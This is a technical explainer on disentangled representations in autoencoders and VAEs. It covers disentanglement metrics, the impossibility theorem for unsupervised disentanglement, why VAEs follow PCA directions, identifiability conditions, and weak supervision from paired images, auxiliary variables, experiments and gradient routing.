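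The scores also depend on the choice of regression model. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in horizontal viewing angle, elevation and the amounts of red, green and blue. They scored ten-coordinate codes with a linear regression that favours using few coordinates, and again with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curved relationships.

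| Code | Disentanglement: linear | Forest | Completeness: linear | Forest | Error: linear | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE (β = 6) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The VAE scored slightly higher than the β-VAE on disentanglement with one regression and lower with the other. Most of the incompleteness came from the viewing angle, which runs through a full circle. In the β-VAE, the angle's completeness was 0.28 with the random forest, compared with at least 0.90 for each colour.

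### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues compared six scores by rank correlation, which measures whether two scores put the same models in the same order. Besides MIG and DCI disentanglement, they included:

- the BetaVAE score, for which a classifier guesses which factor a batch of images has in common
- the FactorVAE score, which makes the same guess from the coordinate that varies least within the batch
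- SAP, which compares the prediction errors of the two coordinates that best predict a factor
- modularity, which uses mutual information to check whether each coordinate depends on one factor only

On dSprites and on versions of it with coloured shapes or painted backgrounds, all the scores except modularity correlated strongly. On the other four datasets, including dSprites with a noisy background, the correlations were mild. The strongest correlations were between BetaVAE and FactorVAE, and between MIG and DCI disentanglement.

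Modularity is a surprising exception, because it is meant to measure the same property as DCI disentanglement. One difference is that modularity weights all coordinates equally, so a nearly unused coordinate counts as much as an important one. The correlation between MIG and DCI depends on which kinds of code the tested models happened to learn, because the two metrics give opposite results on a ring.

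### Testing the decoder

MIG and DCI look only at the codes that the encoder produces. A coordinate can predict a property without controlling it in the decoder's output, which matters to anyone who wants to edit images by changing codes. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, test the decoder directly:

1. Take a code z, decode it and encode the result, which gives a new code h(z).
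2. Replace coordinate j of z with a fresh random value, keep the other coordinates, and decode and encode again.
3. Compare the two results, one coordinate at a time.

The response of coordinate k to a change in coordinate j is Mⱼₖ, where

Mⱼₖ² = ½ × average of ( hₖ(changed z) − hₖ(z) )²

The factor of ½ is there because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2. Mⱼⱼ is close to 1 if decoding and re-encoding preserve the change, and close to 0 if the decoder ignores the coordinate. If two coordinates affect each other about equally, they probably encode one factor together, such as position on a ring, and are best interpreted as a block.

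This test needs no labels, but without them it can't detect coordinates that mix factors. If decoding a code and encoding the result always returned the same code, each coordinate would respond only to itself, even in the rotated code that mixes size and position.

Leeb and colleagues therefore add a version with labels. They take images that differ in one known factor and draw the replacement values from the codes of those images. If a coordinate holds only position, its values barely differ among images that vary only in size, so swapping them has no effect. To compute the causal disentanglement score (CDS), they add up each coordinate's largest response to any factor, divide by the sum of all responses, and rescale the result to a range from 0 to 1, on which the rotated code would score 0.

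The researchers applied the scores to β-VAEs with 24 coordinates, trained on 3D-Shapes, a dataset of rendered rooms that each contain one object:

| β | CDS | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

MIG, CDS and DCI disentanglement rank the models identically, but only MIG makes the best one look badly entangled. This may be because MIG heavily penalizes a factor that is split almost evenly between two coordinates, while CDS and DCI disentanglement ignore the split. In one model with β = 4, five of the six factors were split this way, including the colours of the floor, wall and object.

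The same model shows that a coordinate can help predict a property without mainly controlling it. In the DCI analysis, coordinate 4 had 13% of the importance for predicting the object's size. When the researchers changed coordinate 4 using images that differed only in size, the response was 0.02, compared with 0.99 for coordinate 20. Changing coordinate 20 also moved coordinate 4 somewhat (0.17), but the reverse effect was negligible (0.03). Coordinate 4 mainly controlled shape, and it predicted size because of its link to coordinate 20.

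The test also has a weakness, because it uses the encoder to evaluate the decoder's output. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may be inaccurate when the decoder generates an image unlike the training images.

### Combinations that training left out

All these scores are averages over the evaluation images. A coordinate might track shape perfectly on those images but fail when one of the same shapes appears in a new position.

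In an early check, Eastwood and Williams left out of training any images of reddish teapots seen from above. With the random forest, the VAE's average error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 on these images, which they describe as a very small increase. But the error for the amount of red rose from 0.09 to 0.34. The forest had not been trained on these combinations either, so some of the increase may come from the forest rather than the code.

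In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) designed a stricter test. To obtain highly disentangled codes, they gave the network two images and an instruction naming one factor. The network had to redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second, for example keeping the position and rotation but using the second image's shape. They then selected models with very high disentanglement, typically with DCI-based alignment scores above 0.95.

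The training data lacked a whole range of combinations. From dSprites, the researchers removed all images of squares in the right half of the canvas, a sixth of the dataset. The training data still included squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts everywhere. From 3D-Shapes, they removed pill shapes in half of the colours. From MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm holding objects, they removed cylinders in half of the arm's vertical range.

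The models failed on the missing combinations in all three datasets. Given a square on the right, they typically drew the wrong shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. The encoder contributed to this error by placing the codes of the unseen squares among those of familiar images. On MPI3D the codes shifted less but scattered more widely. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made similar errors, so the decoder can't be the only cause.

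Models did correctly encode and redraw some other combinations missing from their training data, such as certain floor colours with certain wall colours, and particular shapes in front of a salmon background. Montero and colleagues explain the difference by whether two factors affect the same pixels. Floor and wall occupy separate parts of the picture, so a network can learn each colour from its own region, whereas shape and position jointly determine every pixel of the object.

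Shared pixels are not a complete explanation, because horizontal and vertical position also determine the same pixels. When the researchers removed all circles near the centre of the canvas from a dataset that contained only circles, a model with a decoder designed for positions still encoded those circles correctly. It failed when the data contained triangles and squares and only the central squares were missing. A model with separate discrete codes for categories such as shape also failed on dSprites, so forcing categories into continuous coordinates is less likely to be the cause.

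A name such as "shape" for a coordinate is therefore reliable only for the kinds of combinations that the network saw in training. In the dSprites test, the coordinate is correct for squares on the left and for ellipses anywhere, but a square on the right can get the value for an ellipse. This error cannot be detected from a score computed on the training combinations, or from the square's code, because that code lies among the codes of ordinary images.

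## Why unlabelled data do not determine the factors

The scores in the previous section compare a code with known factors. For most data the factors are unknown, so researchers hoped that a suitable training objective would separate them without labels, a goal they call unsupervised disentanglement. No objective can do this for every dataset, because different sets of factors can produce the same data. Some methods still succeed on some datasets, and later work explains much of that success.

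### Penalties that encourage separate coordinates

The best-known unsupervised methods all modify the loss of a VAE.

| Method | Change to the loss |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | multiplies the KL penalty by β |
| AnnealedVAE | penalizes the distance between the KL term and a target C, which rises during training |
| FactorVAE and β-TCVAE | add γ × the total correlation of the codes |
| DIP-VAE-I | adds a penalty on the covariance of the means μ |
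| DIP-VAE-II | adds the same penalty on the covariance of the sampled codes z |

Total correlation, the measure of dependence from the previous section, is zero when the coordinates are independent. A larger β penalizes both dependence between coordinates and the information in the code. Kim and Mnih introduced FactorVAE to penalize only the dependence. Total correlation involves the aggregated posterior, which takes a lot of computation because it is an average over the whole dataset. FactorVAE therefore estimates total correlation with a second network that learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, whose coordinates come from different images. β-TCVAE instead uses a formula that gives a slightly biased estimate from each batch.

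The two versions of DIP-VAE only look at covariances. If C is the covariance matrix of the coordinates, the added term is

λ₁ Σ Cᵢⱼ² (for i ≠ j) + λ₂ Σ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

which is zero when the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) combines these terms in bfVAE, whose loss includes both β times the distance between the KL term and a target C, and γ times the total correlation. With C = 0, setting γ = 0 gives the β-VAE and setting β = 1 gives FactorVAE.

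All these methods rely on the idea that the true factors vary independently, so the coordinates should too.

### Two sets of factors behind the same images

Independence is not enough to identify the factors. Suppose a program draws hearts from two numbers, size s and horizontal position h, which are independent standard Gaussians after rescaling. The rotated code from the first section has the coordinates

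a = (s + h)/√2 and b = (s − h)/√2

The joint density of s and h is

p(s, h) = (1/2π) exp( −(s² + h²)/2 )

Squaring and adding the definitions gives a² + b² = s² + h², because the terms in sh cancel. The change from (s, h) to (a, b) also preserves areas, since it only rotates and reflects the plane. The joint density of a and b is therefore

p(a, b) = (1/2π) exp( −(a² + b²)/2 )

This is the product of two standard Gaussian densities, so a and b are independent as well.

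A second program could draw a and b at random, compute s = (a + b)/√2 and h = (a − b)/√2, and then draw the same heart that the first program draws for those values of s and h. The two programs produce the same images with the same probabilities, but the factors of the first are s and h, and those of the second are a and b. A learning algorithm that receives only the images cannot determine which program made them. A code with one coordinate for s and one for h is disentangled with respect to the first program's factors but entangled with respect to the second's.

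The penalties do not help, because both pairs of coordinates have zero total correlation and the same covariance matrix.

### Factors that are not Gaussian

The same rotation does not give independent variables if s and h are uniform between 0 and 1. The possible pairs then fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When a is near its maximum, b can barely vary, so a and b are dependent and an algorithm could reject them as the factors. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, uses this kind of evidence. It can undo a linear mixture of independent sources as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

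But a nonlinear mixture can preserve independence for uniform factors too.

1. Replace each factor by the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile.
2. Rotate the two Gaussian values by 45 degrees, as before.
3. Convert each result back to its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.

Each step keeps the two numbers independent. For example, the factors (0.9, 0.6) become the Gaussian values (1.28, 0.25), then (1.09, 0.73) after the rotation, and finally (0.86, 0.77). If the first factor drops to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.6, the result is (0.57, 0.43), so changing one original factor changes both new ones.

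This construction is the core of the theorem that Locatello and colleagues prove. Take two or more independent factors z with any continuous distribution that has a density. There are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the possible factor values to themselves for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

Every new factor depends on every old one. For more than two factors, the proof replaces the 45-degree rotation with a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained a similar result for nonlinear ICA in 1999. The new theorem adds an explicit way to build completely entangled alternatives.

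Discrete factors can be ambiguous as well. If two switches are independently on or off with equal probability, then whether the first switch is on and whether the two switches agree are also independent. Each of these is equally likely to be true or false, and together they determine the states of both switches, just as the states of both switches determine them.

### What the theorem leaves open

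The theorem places no restriction on how the data are generated and treats every decoder as equally acceptable. An assumption that excludes some decoders can therefore still identify one set of factors. Locatello and colleagues stress that this requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model must be biased towards a particular solution, and the data must come from a process for which that solution is correct.

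A general preference for simple decoders may not be enough to determine the factors. In the Gaussian example, a network that decodes s and h needs only one extra matrix multiplication to decode a and b, and its first layer can absorb that multiplication. Useful assumptions have to be about how the individual coordinates affect the image.

### The 2019 study

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the methods work in practice. They trained all six on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same type of network and ten coordinates. The researchers fixed the strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

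No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a good seed with a poor setting often scored higher than a bad seed with a good setting.

Researchers could not rely on the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full VAE objective or the total correlation to identify the good runs without labels, because these measures did not consistently predict the disentanglement scores.

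A researcher might instead find good settings on a dataset with known factors and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, Locatello and colleagues chose the setting that scored best for one seed, used it to train a model with another seed, and compared that model with a randomly selected one. The table shows how often the model with the chosen setting did at least as well in 10,000 trials.

| | On another dataset | On the same dataset |
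|---|---|---|
| By another score | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| By the same score | 59.3% | 80.7% |

Two randomly selected models would each win about half the time, so transfer to a new dataset helps only a little. The 80.7% is much better, but reaching it requires labels for the dataset the researcher wants to analyse.

The study also found that stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the means, which researchers normally use as the code. This is probably because sampling adds independent noise to each coordinate, which hides correlations between the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, as it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

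*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* extends the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, and reaches the same conclusions.

### Why separate noise for each coordinate helps

VAEs separate factors more often than plain autoencoders do, although the result depends heavily on the random seed. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) trace this advantage to the encoder's separate noise for each coordinate, as Burgess and colleagues had suspected. Designers had chosen this kind of noise mainly for computational convenience.

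Rotating the code leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged, as described in the first section, but only if the noise can rotate with the code. When the encoder outputs a separate spread for each coordinate, the codes for one image form a cloud whose long and short axes lie along the coordinate axes. If size has σ = 0.1 and position has σ = 0.5, rotating the code by 45 degrees tilts the cloud. The encoder cannot output a tilted cloud, so it has to use one aligned with the axes, which usually makes reconstruction worse.

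Rolínek and colleagues show the effect with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three numbers:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise with spreads σₓ and σᵧ causes an average squared error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². When the spreads are small, holding the KL penalty constant roughly fixes their product P = σₓσᵧ. The encoder can still choose how to divide the noise between the coordinates. The best choice puts little noise on x, which has a large effect, and more on y. The error is then 2√(50 × 3) P, or about 24.5P.

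After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², and its minimum is about 52.4P. Both coordinates now have a large effect on the output, so the encoder can no longer use low precision for one of them. The rotated code carries the same information as the original but produces more than twice the error.

In general, the smallest possible error depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns, the vectors that describe how each coordinate changes the output. For a given decoder, this product is smallest when the code is rotated so that the columns are perpendicular. If the decoder is linear, the columns then lie along the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. A curved decoder has different columns at each point, so the best rotation can vary from point to point.

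Two coordinates of an image are perpendicular if the pixel changes they cause, multiplied pixel by pixel, add up to zero. Growing a white square brightens pixels at both its left and right edges. Moving it to the right brightens pixels at the right edge and darkens them at the left, so the products cancel, and size and position are perpendicular. The mixtures a and b are perpendicular only if growing and moving have equally strong effects.

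Horizontal and vertical movements of a square have equally strong effects. Rotating these two coordinates by any angle, for example to the two diagonals, keeps them perpendicular, so this mechanism does not favour horizontal and vertical.

In their proof, Rolínek and colleagues optimise only the noise and the local rotation of the code, holding the rest of the network fixed. To test the result in full training, they compared ordinary models with a β-VAE whose encoder could tilt its noise. The table gives their results on dSprites. The disentanglement score is a version of MIG, and the last column measures how far the decoder's columns are from being perpendicular.

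| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with tilted noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Allowing tilted noise removed most of the β-VAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, found the same effect with an even more flexible encoder distribution. On 3D-Shapes, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The pressure towards independent coordinates was unchanged, so independence does not by itself explain the success of these models.

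### Small changes to the images

If VAEs follow the directions in which pixels vary most, they find the true factors only when those directions match the factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* by changing the images slightly without changing the factors.

The researchers trained several β-VAEs and selected the most and least disentangled ones. They then trained another network to compute a faint pattern from each image's true factors, and added that pattern to the image. The pattern made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder from the disentangled one. On dSprites, where black is 0 and white is 1, it changed each pixel by at most 0.1. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

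The table gives the average MIG over ten new training runs.

| Model | dSprites: original | Pattern | Noise | 3D-Shapes: original | Pattern | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D-Shapes, the pattern cut the scores of all three VAEs by more than half, while noise did not lower them. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone also lowered the scores, and FactorVAE scored lower with noise than with the pattern. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hides factors with small effects on the pixels, such as rotation.

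Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method, learns from the order of images in time. Its scores barely changed, so a method with that extra information could still recover the factors from the altered images.

These images were designed to make VAEs fail, and VAEs may do better on ordinary photographs. But ordinary photographs weren't designed to suit VAEs either, so success on the standard datasets is weak evidence that a VAE will find the right factors elsewhere.

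### Assumptions that identify the factors

Later theory asks when perpendicular effects are enough to determine the factors. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts with an exact formula for the encoder covariance Σ that maximises the objective of a VAE with Gaussian output:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) × average of [ JᵀJ − (x − g(z))ᵀH ]

J contains the first derivatives of the decoder g, H contains its second derivatives, s² is the variance of the output noise, and the average is over the codes for one input. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ measure how much the effects of different coordinates overlap. An encoder with a separate spread for each coordinate has a diagonal Σ, so it can satisfy the formula only if the average on the right-hand side is also diagonal.

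Allen then defines a code as disentangled if the distribution of the decoded data splits into independent one-dimensional parts, one for each coordinate. For a smooth decoder with independent coordinates, this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- Different coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions.
- The strength of each coordinate's effect does not depend on the values of the others.

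Under some further technical conditions, a model that satisfies both and matches the data must recover the true independent parts, apart from their order and signs.

The VAE formula encourages these conditions but does not guarantee them. It constrains an average over codes rather than each code separately, and overlaps in its two terms could cancel. It also does not constrain regions where the encoder places no codes. Allen argues that these gaps may explain why training succeeds only sometimes. A larger β spreads each input's codes over a wider region, so the formula encourages the conditions across more of the latent space.

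The second condition excludes some factors that a person would call separate. Moving a large heart by one pixel changes more pixels than moving a small one, so how much the position coordinate changes the image depends on the heart's size. Under this definition, even a code with one coordinate for size and one for position is not disentangled.

Perpendicular effects alone do not determine the factors, as an example from Simon and colleagues shows. A ball's position on a field can be given by two Cartesian coordinates, or by its distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, changing one number moves the ball perpendicular to the direction it moves when the other changes.

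Simon and colleagues therefore add a condition on how the factors occur together. They prove that the factors are determined, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, if their effects are perpendicular everywhere and one of the following holds:

- The factors are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- Every combination of factor values within a limited range is possible, even if some are rare.

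The proof also requires that any interaction between factors be visible when they vary one at a time.

On a rectangular field, the second option selects the Cartesian coordinates, because every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, while the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners. On a round field it would favour distance and direction, at least away from the exact centre. The preferred factors thus depend on the shape of the field, even though a person might want Cartesian coordinates in both cases.

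Simon and colleagues fitted 720 normalizing flows to data they had generated to meet their assumptions, with three, six or nine factors. Flows with a penalty on overlapping effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. Flows without the penalty fitted the data equally well but did not recover the factors.

The paper presents its results as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The results are compatible with the theorem, which rules out success for arbitrary data but not for data that meet assumptions of this kind. In practice, it is hard to know whether real data meet them. For instance, smiling and opening the mouth both change the pixels around a person's lips, and their effects may well overlap.

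### What recurs from one training run to the next

When the factors are unknown, a researcher can at least train a model several times and check what stays the same across runs. Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) did this with aerodynamic data in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*.

Their simplest dataset comes from the theory of very thin wings. It contains 55 curves of air pressure along a wing section, one for each combination of five amounts of curvature (camber) and eleven angles between the wing and the airflow. Each curve has 257 points. The researchers trained plain autoencoders with two latent coordinates and no disentanglement penalty.

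The coordinates differed in direction, scale and orientation across four runs, but the 55 codes formed a similar regular grid each time, with the angle varying along one set of lines and the camber along the other. A linear formula recovered both quantities from the two coordinates with an R² of about 1 in every run.

This dataset is an easy case because, in the theory, pressure depends linearly on both quantities. The curves therefore lie on a flat plane, which PCA would also find. A nonlinear autoencoder could have bent the plane but did not. Tognaccini and colleagues report that the physical organisation also appears for more complex flows, including ones that separate from the wing.

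The arrangement of the codes recurred, but the meaning of each coordinate did not. The researchers needed the known angles and cambers to find the right directions in the grid. This is useful to someone with such measurements, but someone with only the autoencoder would still face the ambiguity of the rotated code.

Even when two runs separate the same factors, they may number those factors differently. Coordinate 2 might hold size in one run and position in the next. Lang and colleagues call this label switching and warn that averaging results over runs can mix unrelated coordinates. One of their methods uses traversals to measure how much each output feature varies, which also works for tabular data, where there are no images to inspect. They use a greedy procedure to match coordinates across runs before combining the results.

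Matching coordinates across runs can undo a change of order but not a mixture. If one run has coordinates for s and h and another has coordinates for a and b, renumbering them can't make the runs agree. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the coordinates are the right ones, because a faint pattern like that of Zietlow and colleagues could lead many runs to the same entangled code.

### Natural abstractions

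The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, may give a more general reason to expect different learners to find the same factors. It starts from the observation that most details of an object have no effect on anything far away. For example, a gear's angle of rotation affects the rest of a machine, but the exact positions of the gear's atoms hardly matter. An abstraction in this sense is a short summary that keeps the information relevant at a distance. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learning system, including people and neural networks, will arrive at the same summaries because the world makes those summaries useful for prediction.

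If so, the world would supply some of the assumptions that the impossibility theorem requires. Some evidence fits this view. Researchers have found similar visual features in separately trained image networks. CLIP, an OpenAI network that connects images with text, has a unit that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

The hypothesis gets less support from image classifiers, which tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Its defenders reply that these networks learn from still pictures, while people see objects move, and that learners with different data should differ. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the prediction for an autoencoder trained on a single collection of images.

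Experiments on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that mislead a classifier, raise a more serious difficulty. Researchers built training images in which the only patterns useful for predicting the label were ones people do not notice. Networks trained on these images still classified ordinary images well, and networks of other designs could also use the patterns. Different networks can therefore converge on features that people cannot interpret.

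People do not always use the same concepts either. Polynesian navigators used concepts that modern sailors find hard to follow, though both could cross an ocean. One response is to claim only that there is a limited set of useful abstractions, but someone interpreting a network would still have to work out which of them it had learned.

For latent spaces, the main limitation is that the hypothesis concerns what information a summary contains, not how the summary divides it among coordinates. For example, the state of two gears can be summarized by their angles or by the sum and difference of those angles. If none of these values wraps at a full turn, each summary can be computed from the other, so they are equally good. Preferring the separate angles requires a further assumption, such as that each distant event depends on only one gear, as when one gear drives a clock's hands and the other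 its bell.

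## Extra information that ties coordinates to chosen factors

Images alone do not determine whether a code should represent size and position or two mixtures of them, but other information can. Pairs of images with something in common, or a record of when each image was taken, may be enough. Other methods use the outcomes of experiments, a few labels, or an assumption about the form of the code.

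### Pairs of images that share a factor

Take the hearts with size s and horizontal position h again, and the rotated code a = (s + h)/√2, b = (s − h)/√2. Suppose the images now come in pairs. In each pair one factor stays the same and the other changes, but nobody records which. In this pair, only the position changes:

| Code | First image | Second image | Coordinates that change |
|---|---|---|---|
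| (s, h) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | one |
| (a, b) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0) | both |

Requiring one coordinate to stay fixed in every training pair rules out the rotated code. This constraint allows only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which just reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They assume that the factors are independent and continuous, that the images depend on them smoothly and reversibly, and that the number of factors that change in each pair is known. With unlimited data, any model of this form that reproduces the distribution of pairs then has one coordinate for each factor, although the coordinates may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately.

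The proof compares pairs that share different factors. Suppose some pairs share size and horizontal position, and others share size and vertical position. Coordinates that stay fixed in the first kind can't depend on vertical position, and those that stay fixed in the second can't depend on horizontal position. A coordinate that stays fixed in both can therefore depend only on size. Each factor must be the only one shared by two kinds of pairs. If size and horizontal position always changed together, comparing pairs could not separate them. The theorem also doesn't cover a heart that turns through a full circle, because no single number can represent its angle smoothly and reversibly.

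In practice nobody knows how many factors changed, so the researchers' method, Ada-GVAE, estimates it for each pair:

1. Encode both images, which gives two distributions for every coordinate.
2. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions, one coordinate at a time.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, and treat the coordinates below it as shared.
4. Replace the means and variances of each shared coordinate by their averages over the two images.
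5. Decode both images and apply the usual β-VAE loss.

A shared coordinate has the same value for both images, so the other coordinates have to encode any differences between them. The threshold can miss a small change, although Locatello and colleagues say it always finds the right number of changes once the code is disentangled. For example, if the divergences are 0, 0.5 and 4, the threshold is 2, and the method averages the second coordinate even though it changed.

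The table gives the median DCI disentanglement when a random number of factors could change in each pair.

| Data | β-VAE | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.186 | 0.304 | 0.479 |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 0.280 | 0.327 | 0.338 |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 0.225 | 0.278 | 0.540 |
| 3D-Shapes | 0.588 | 0.709 | 0.946 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 0.195 | 0.287 | 0.401 |

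Pairs helped a lot on every dataset except SmallNORB. The researchers selected the Ada-GVAE models by reconstruction loss, which needs no labels. When they used the true factors to select the best unsupervised models, those models did roughly as well as the Ada-GVAE models. Much of the benefit of pairs is therefore that they make good results more reliable.

The method worked best when only one factor changed. As more factors changed, the scores approached those of a β-VAE. Labelling the changed factor generally improved a related model's scores on MPI3D, but lowered them when other, unlabelled factors had changed too. All the image pairs were artificial, made by drawing new values for some of an image's known factors. The motivating example is neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm, where the changes might be less tidy.

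Weak supervision can also come from labels for only some factors, or from pairs ranked by a factor. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses what each can guarantee.

### Time, class and other auxiliary variables

Many datasets include an auxiliary variable for each observation, such as its time or class. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) train a classifier to distinguish observations paired with their real auxiliary values from observations paired with randomised ones. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) incorporate auxiliary variables into a VAE, which they call the identifiable VAE.

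An ordinary VAE uses the same prior for every input, while the prior in the identifiable VAE depends on the auxiliary variable u. A function, which can be a neural network, maps u to a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and the KL penalty compares the encoder's output with the resulting prior. The coordinates must be independent given each value of u.

Suppose the hearts come in two equally large batches. In the first, size has a spread of 2 and position a spread of 0.5, and in the second these are reversed. Size and position are independent within each batch. The covariance of the rotated coordinates a and b is

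(σₛ² − σₕ²)/2

which is 1.875 in the first batch and −1.875 in the second. Over the whole dataset these cancel, so a and b look uncorrelated. Within a batch, however, their correlation is 0.88 or −0.88, and a prior with independent coordinates cannot fit that.

If the batches differed only in their average size and position, with equal Gaussian spreads, a and b would be independent in both batches, and the coordinates could still be rotated. The theorem's stronger guarantee therefore holds only when, roughly speaking, more than the mean changes with u. Under this guarantee, the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The theorem also requires that different codes give different outputs, apart from noise.

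Khemakhem and colleagues report that, on synthetic data with known factors, their model closely approximated the true joint distribution of factors and data, while an ordinary VAE did not. Their theorem requires the factors to be independent given the auxiliary variable u, so it does not apply if, for example, large hearts tend to appear on the right within every batch.

### Experiments that depend on different factors

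In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) use the fact that different experiments, which they call actions, depend on different properties of an object.

A basic example is an object with mass m and charge q. One action measures its weight, which depends only on m. Another measures the force on it in a fixed electric field, which depends only on q. With the code (m, q), a decoder can predict each outcome from one coordinate. With the code (m, m + q), it needs both coordinates to predict the electric force, although the outcome is a single number.

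The researchers call a code minimal if, for each action, the coordinates it uses and its outcome determine each other continuously, with no redundant coordinates. They prove that, under some technical conditions, any minimal code separates the factors that several actions share from all the others. With actions for weight alone, electric force alone and both together, every minimal code separates mass m from charge q. Without the action for electric force alone, the code (m, m + q) is also minimal, and only m is sure to have its own coordinate.

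Their network, VAIR, changes a VAE as follows:

1. One encoder receives the observation and outputs the mean of each coordinate.
2. A second encoder receives the action and outputs the amount of noise for each coordinate.
3. The decoder receives the noisy code and the action, and predicts the action's outcome.

The KL penalty is larger for more precise coordinates, so the second encoder learns to add heavy noise to the coordinates an action doesn't need. Its output therefore also shows which coordinates matter for which experiment.

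In an abstract test with four factors, the outcome of one action depended on factors 1 and 2, and the outcome of the other depended on factors 2, 3 and 4. VAIR had six coordinates and switched off two. It used one of the remaining four for both actions, and that coordinate depended only on factor 2, as the theorem predicts. The two coordinates used only for the second action held mixtures of factors. Over 20 runs, factor 2 had a nearly perfect MIG, but the average for the other factors was much lower. The theorem does not guarantee that factors that always appear together will be separated.

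The researchers then simulated a charged particle. One action collided it with a heavier, uncharged object, and the other switched on an electric field. They expected the coordinates to be mass m and charge q, but the network learned m and q/m. The particle's acceleration in the field is proportional to q/m, so q/m alone predicts its path, whereas a code with separate m and q would need both. When they added a strong external magnetic field, each outcome depended on both mass and charge, and the coordinates became mixtures of the two.

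In a simulation of two quantum bits, whose state takes 15 numbers to describe, VAIR learned 15 coordinates and used exactly one to predict each measurement. A different set of measurements would have produced different coordinates.

### Sending gradients to chosen coordinates

Someone who already knows which concept a coordinate should represent can use labels to assign it. Gradient routing does this without adding the labels to the loss. Training normally works backwards from the loss through the network to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Gradient routing blocks this backward signal along some paths, depending on the example's label.

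One of the method's developers used it to train a VAE on handwritten digits, with one coordinate reserved for each of the ten digits. For an image of a 7, the network computes all ten coordinates and the usual VAE loss, but the gradient reaches the encoder only through the coordinate reserved for 7. After training, the largest coordinate was the one reserved for the correct digit in 92.58% of images, although no term in the loss rewarded this.

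The developer trained this demonstration model several times to get one that behaved well. Its reconstructions were poor. One likely reason is that a single number has to encode the slant, thickness and shape of a 7, so the coordinate labelled "7" still mixes several properties.

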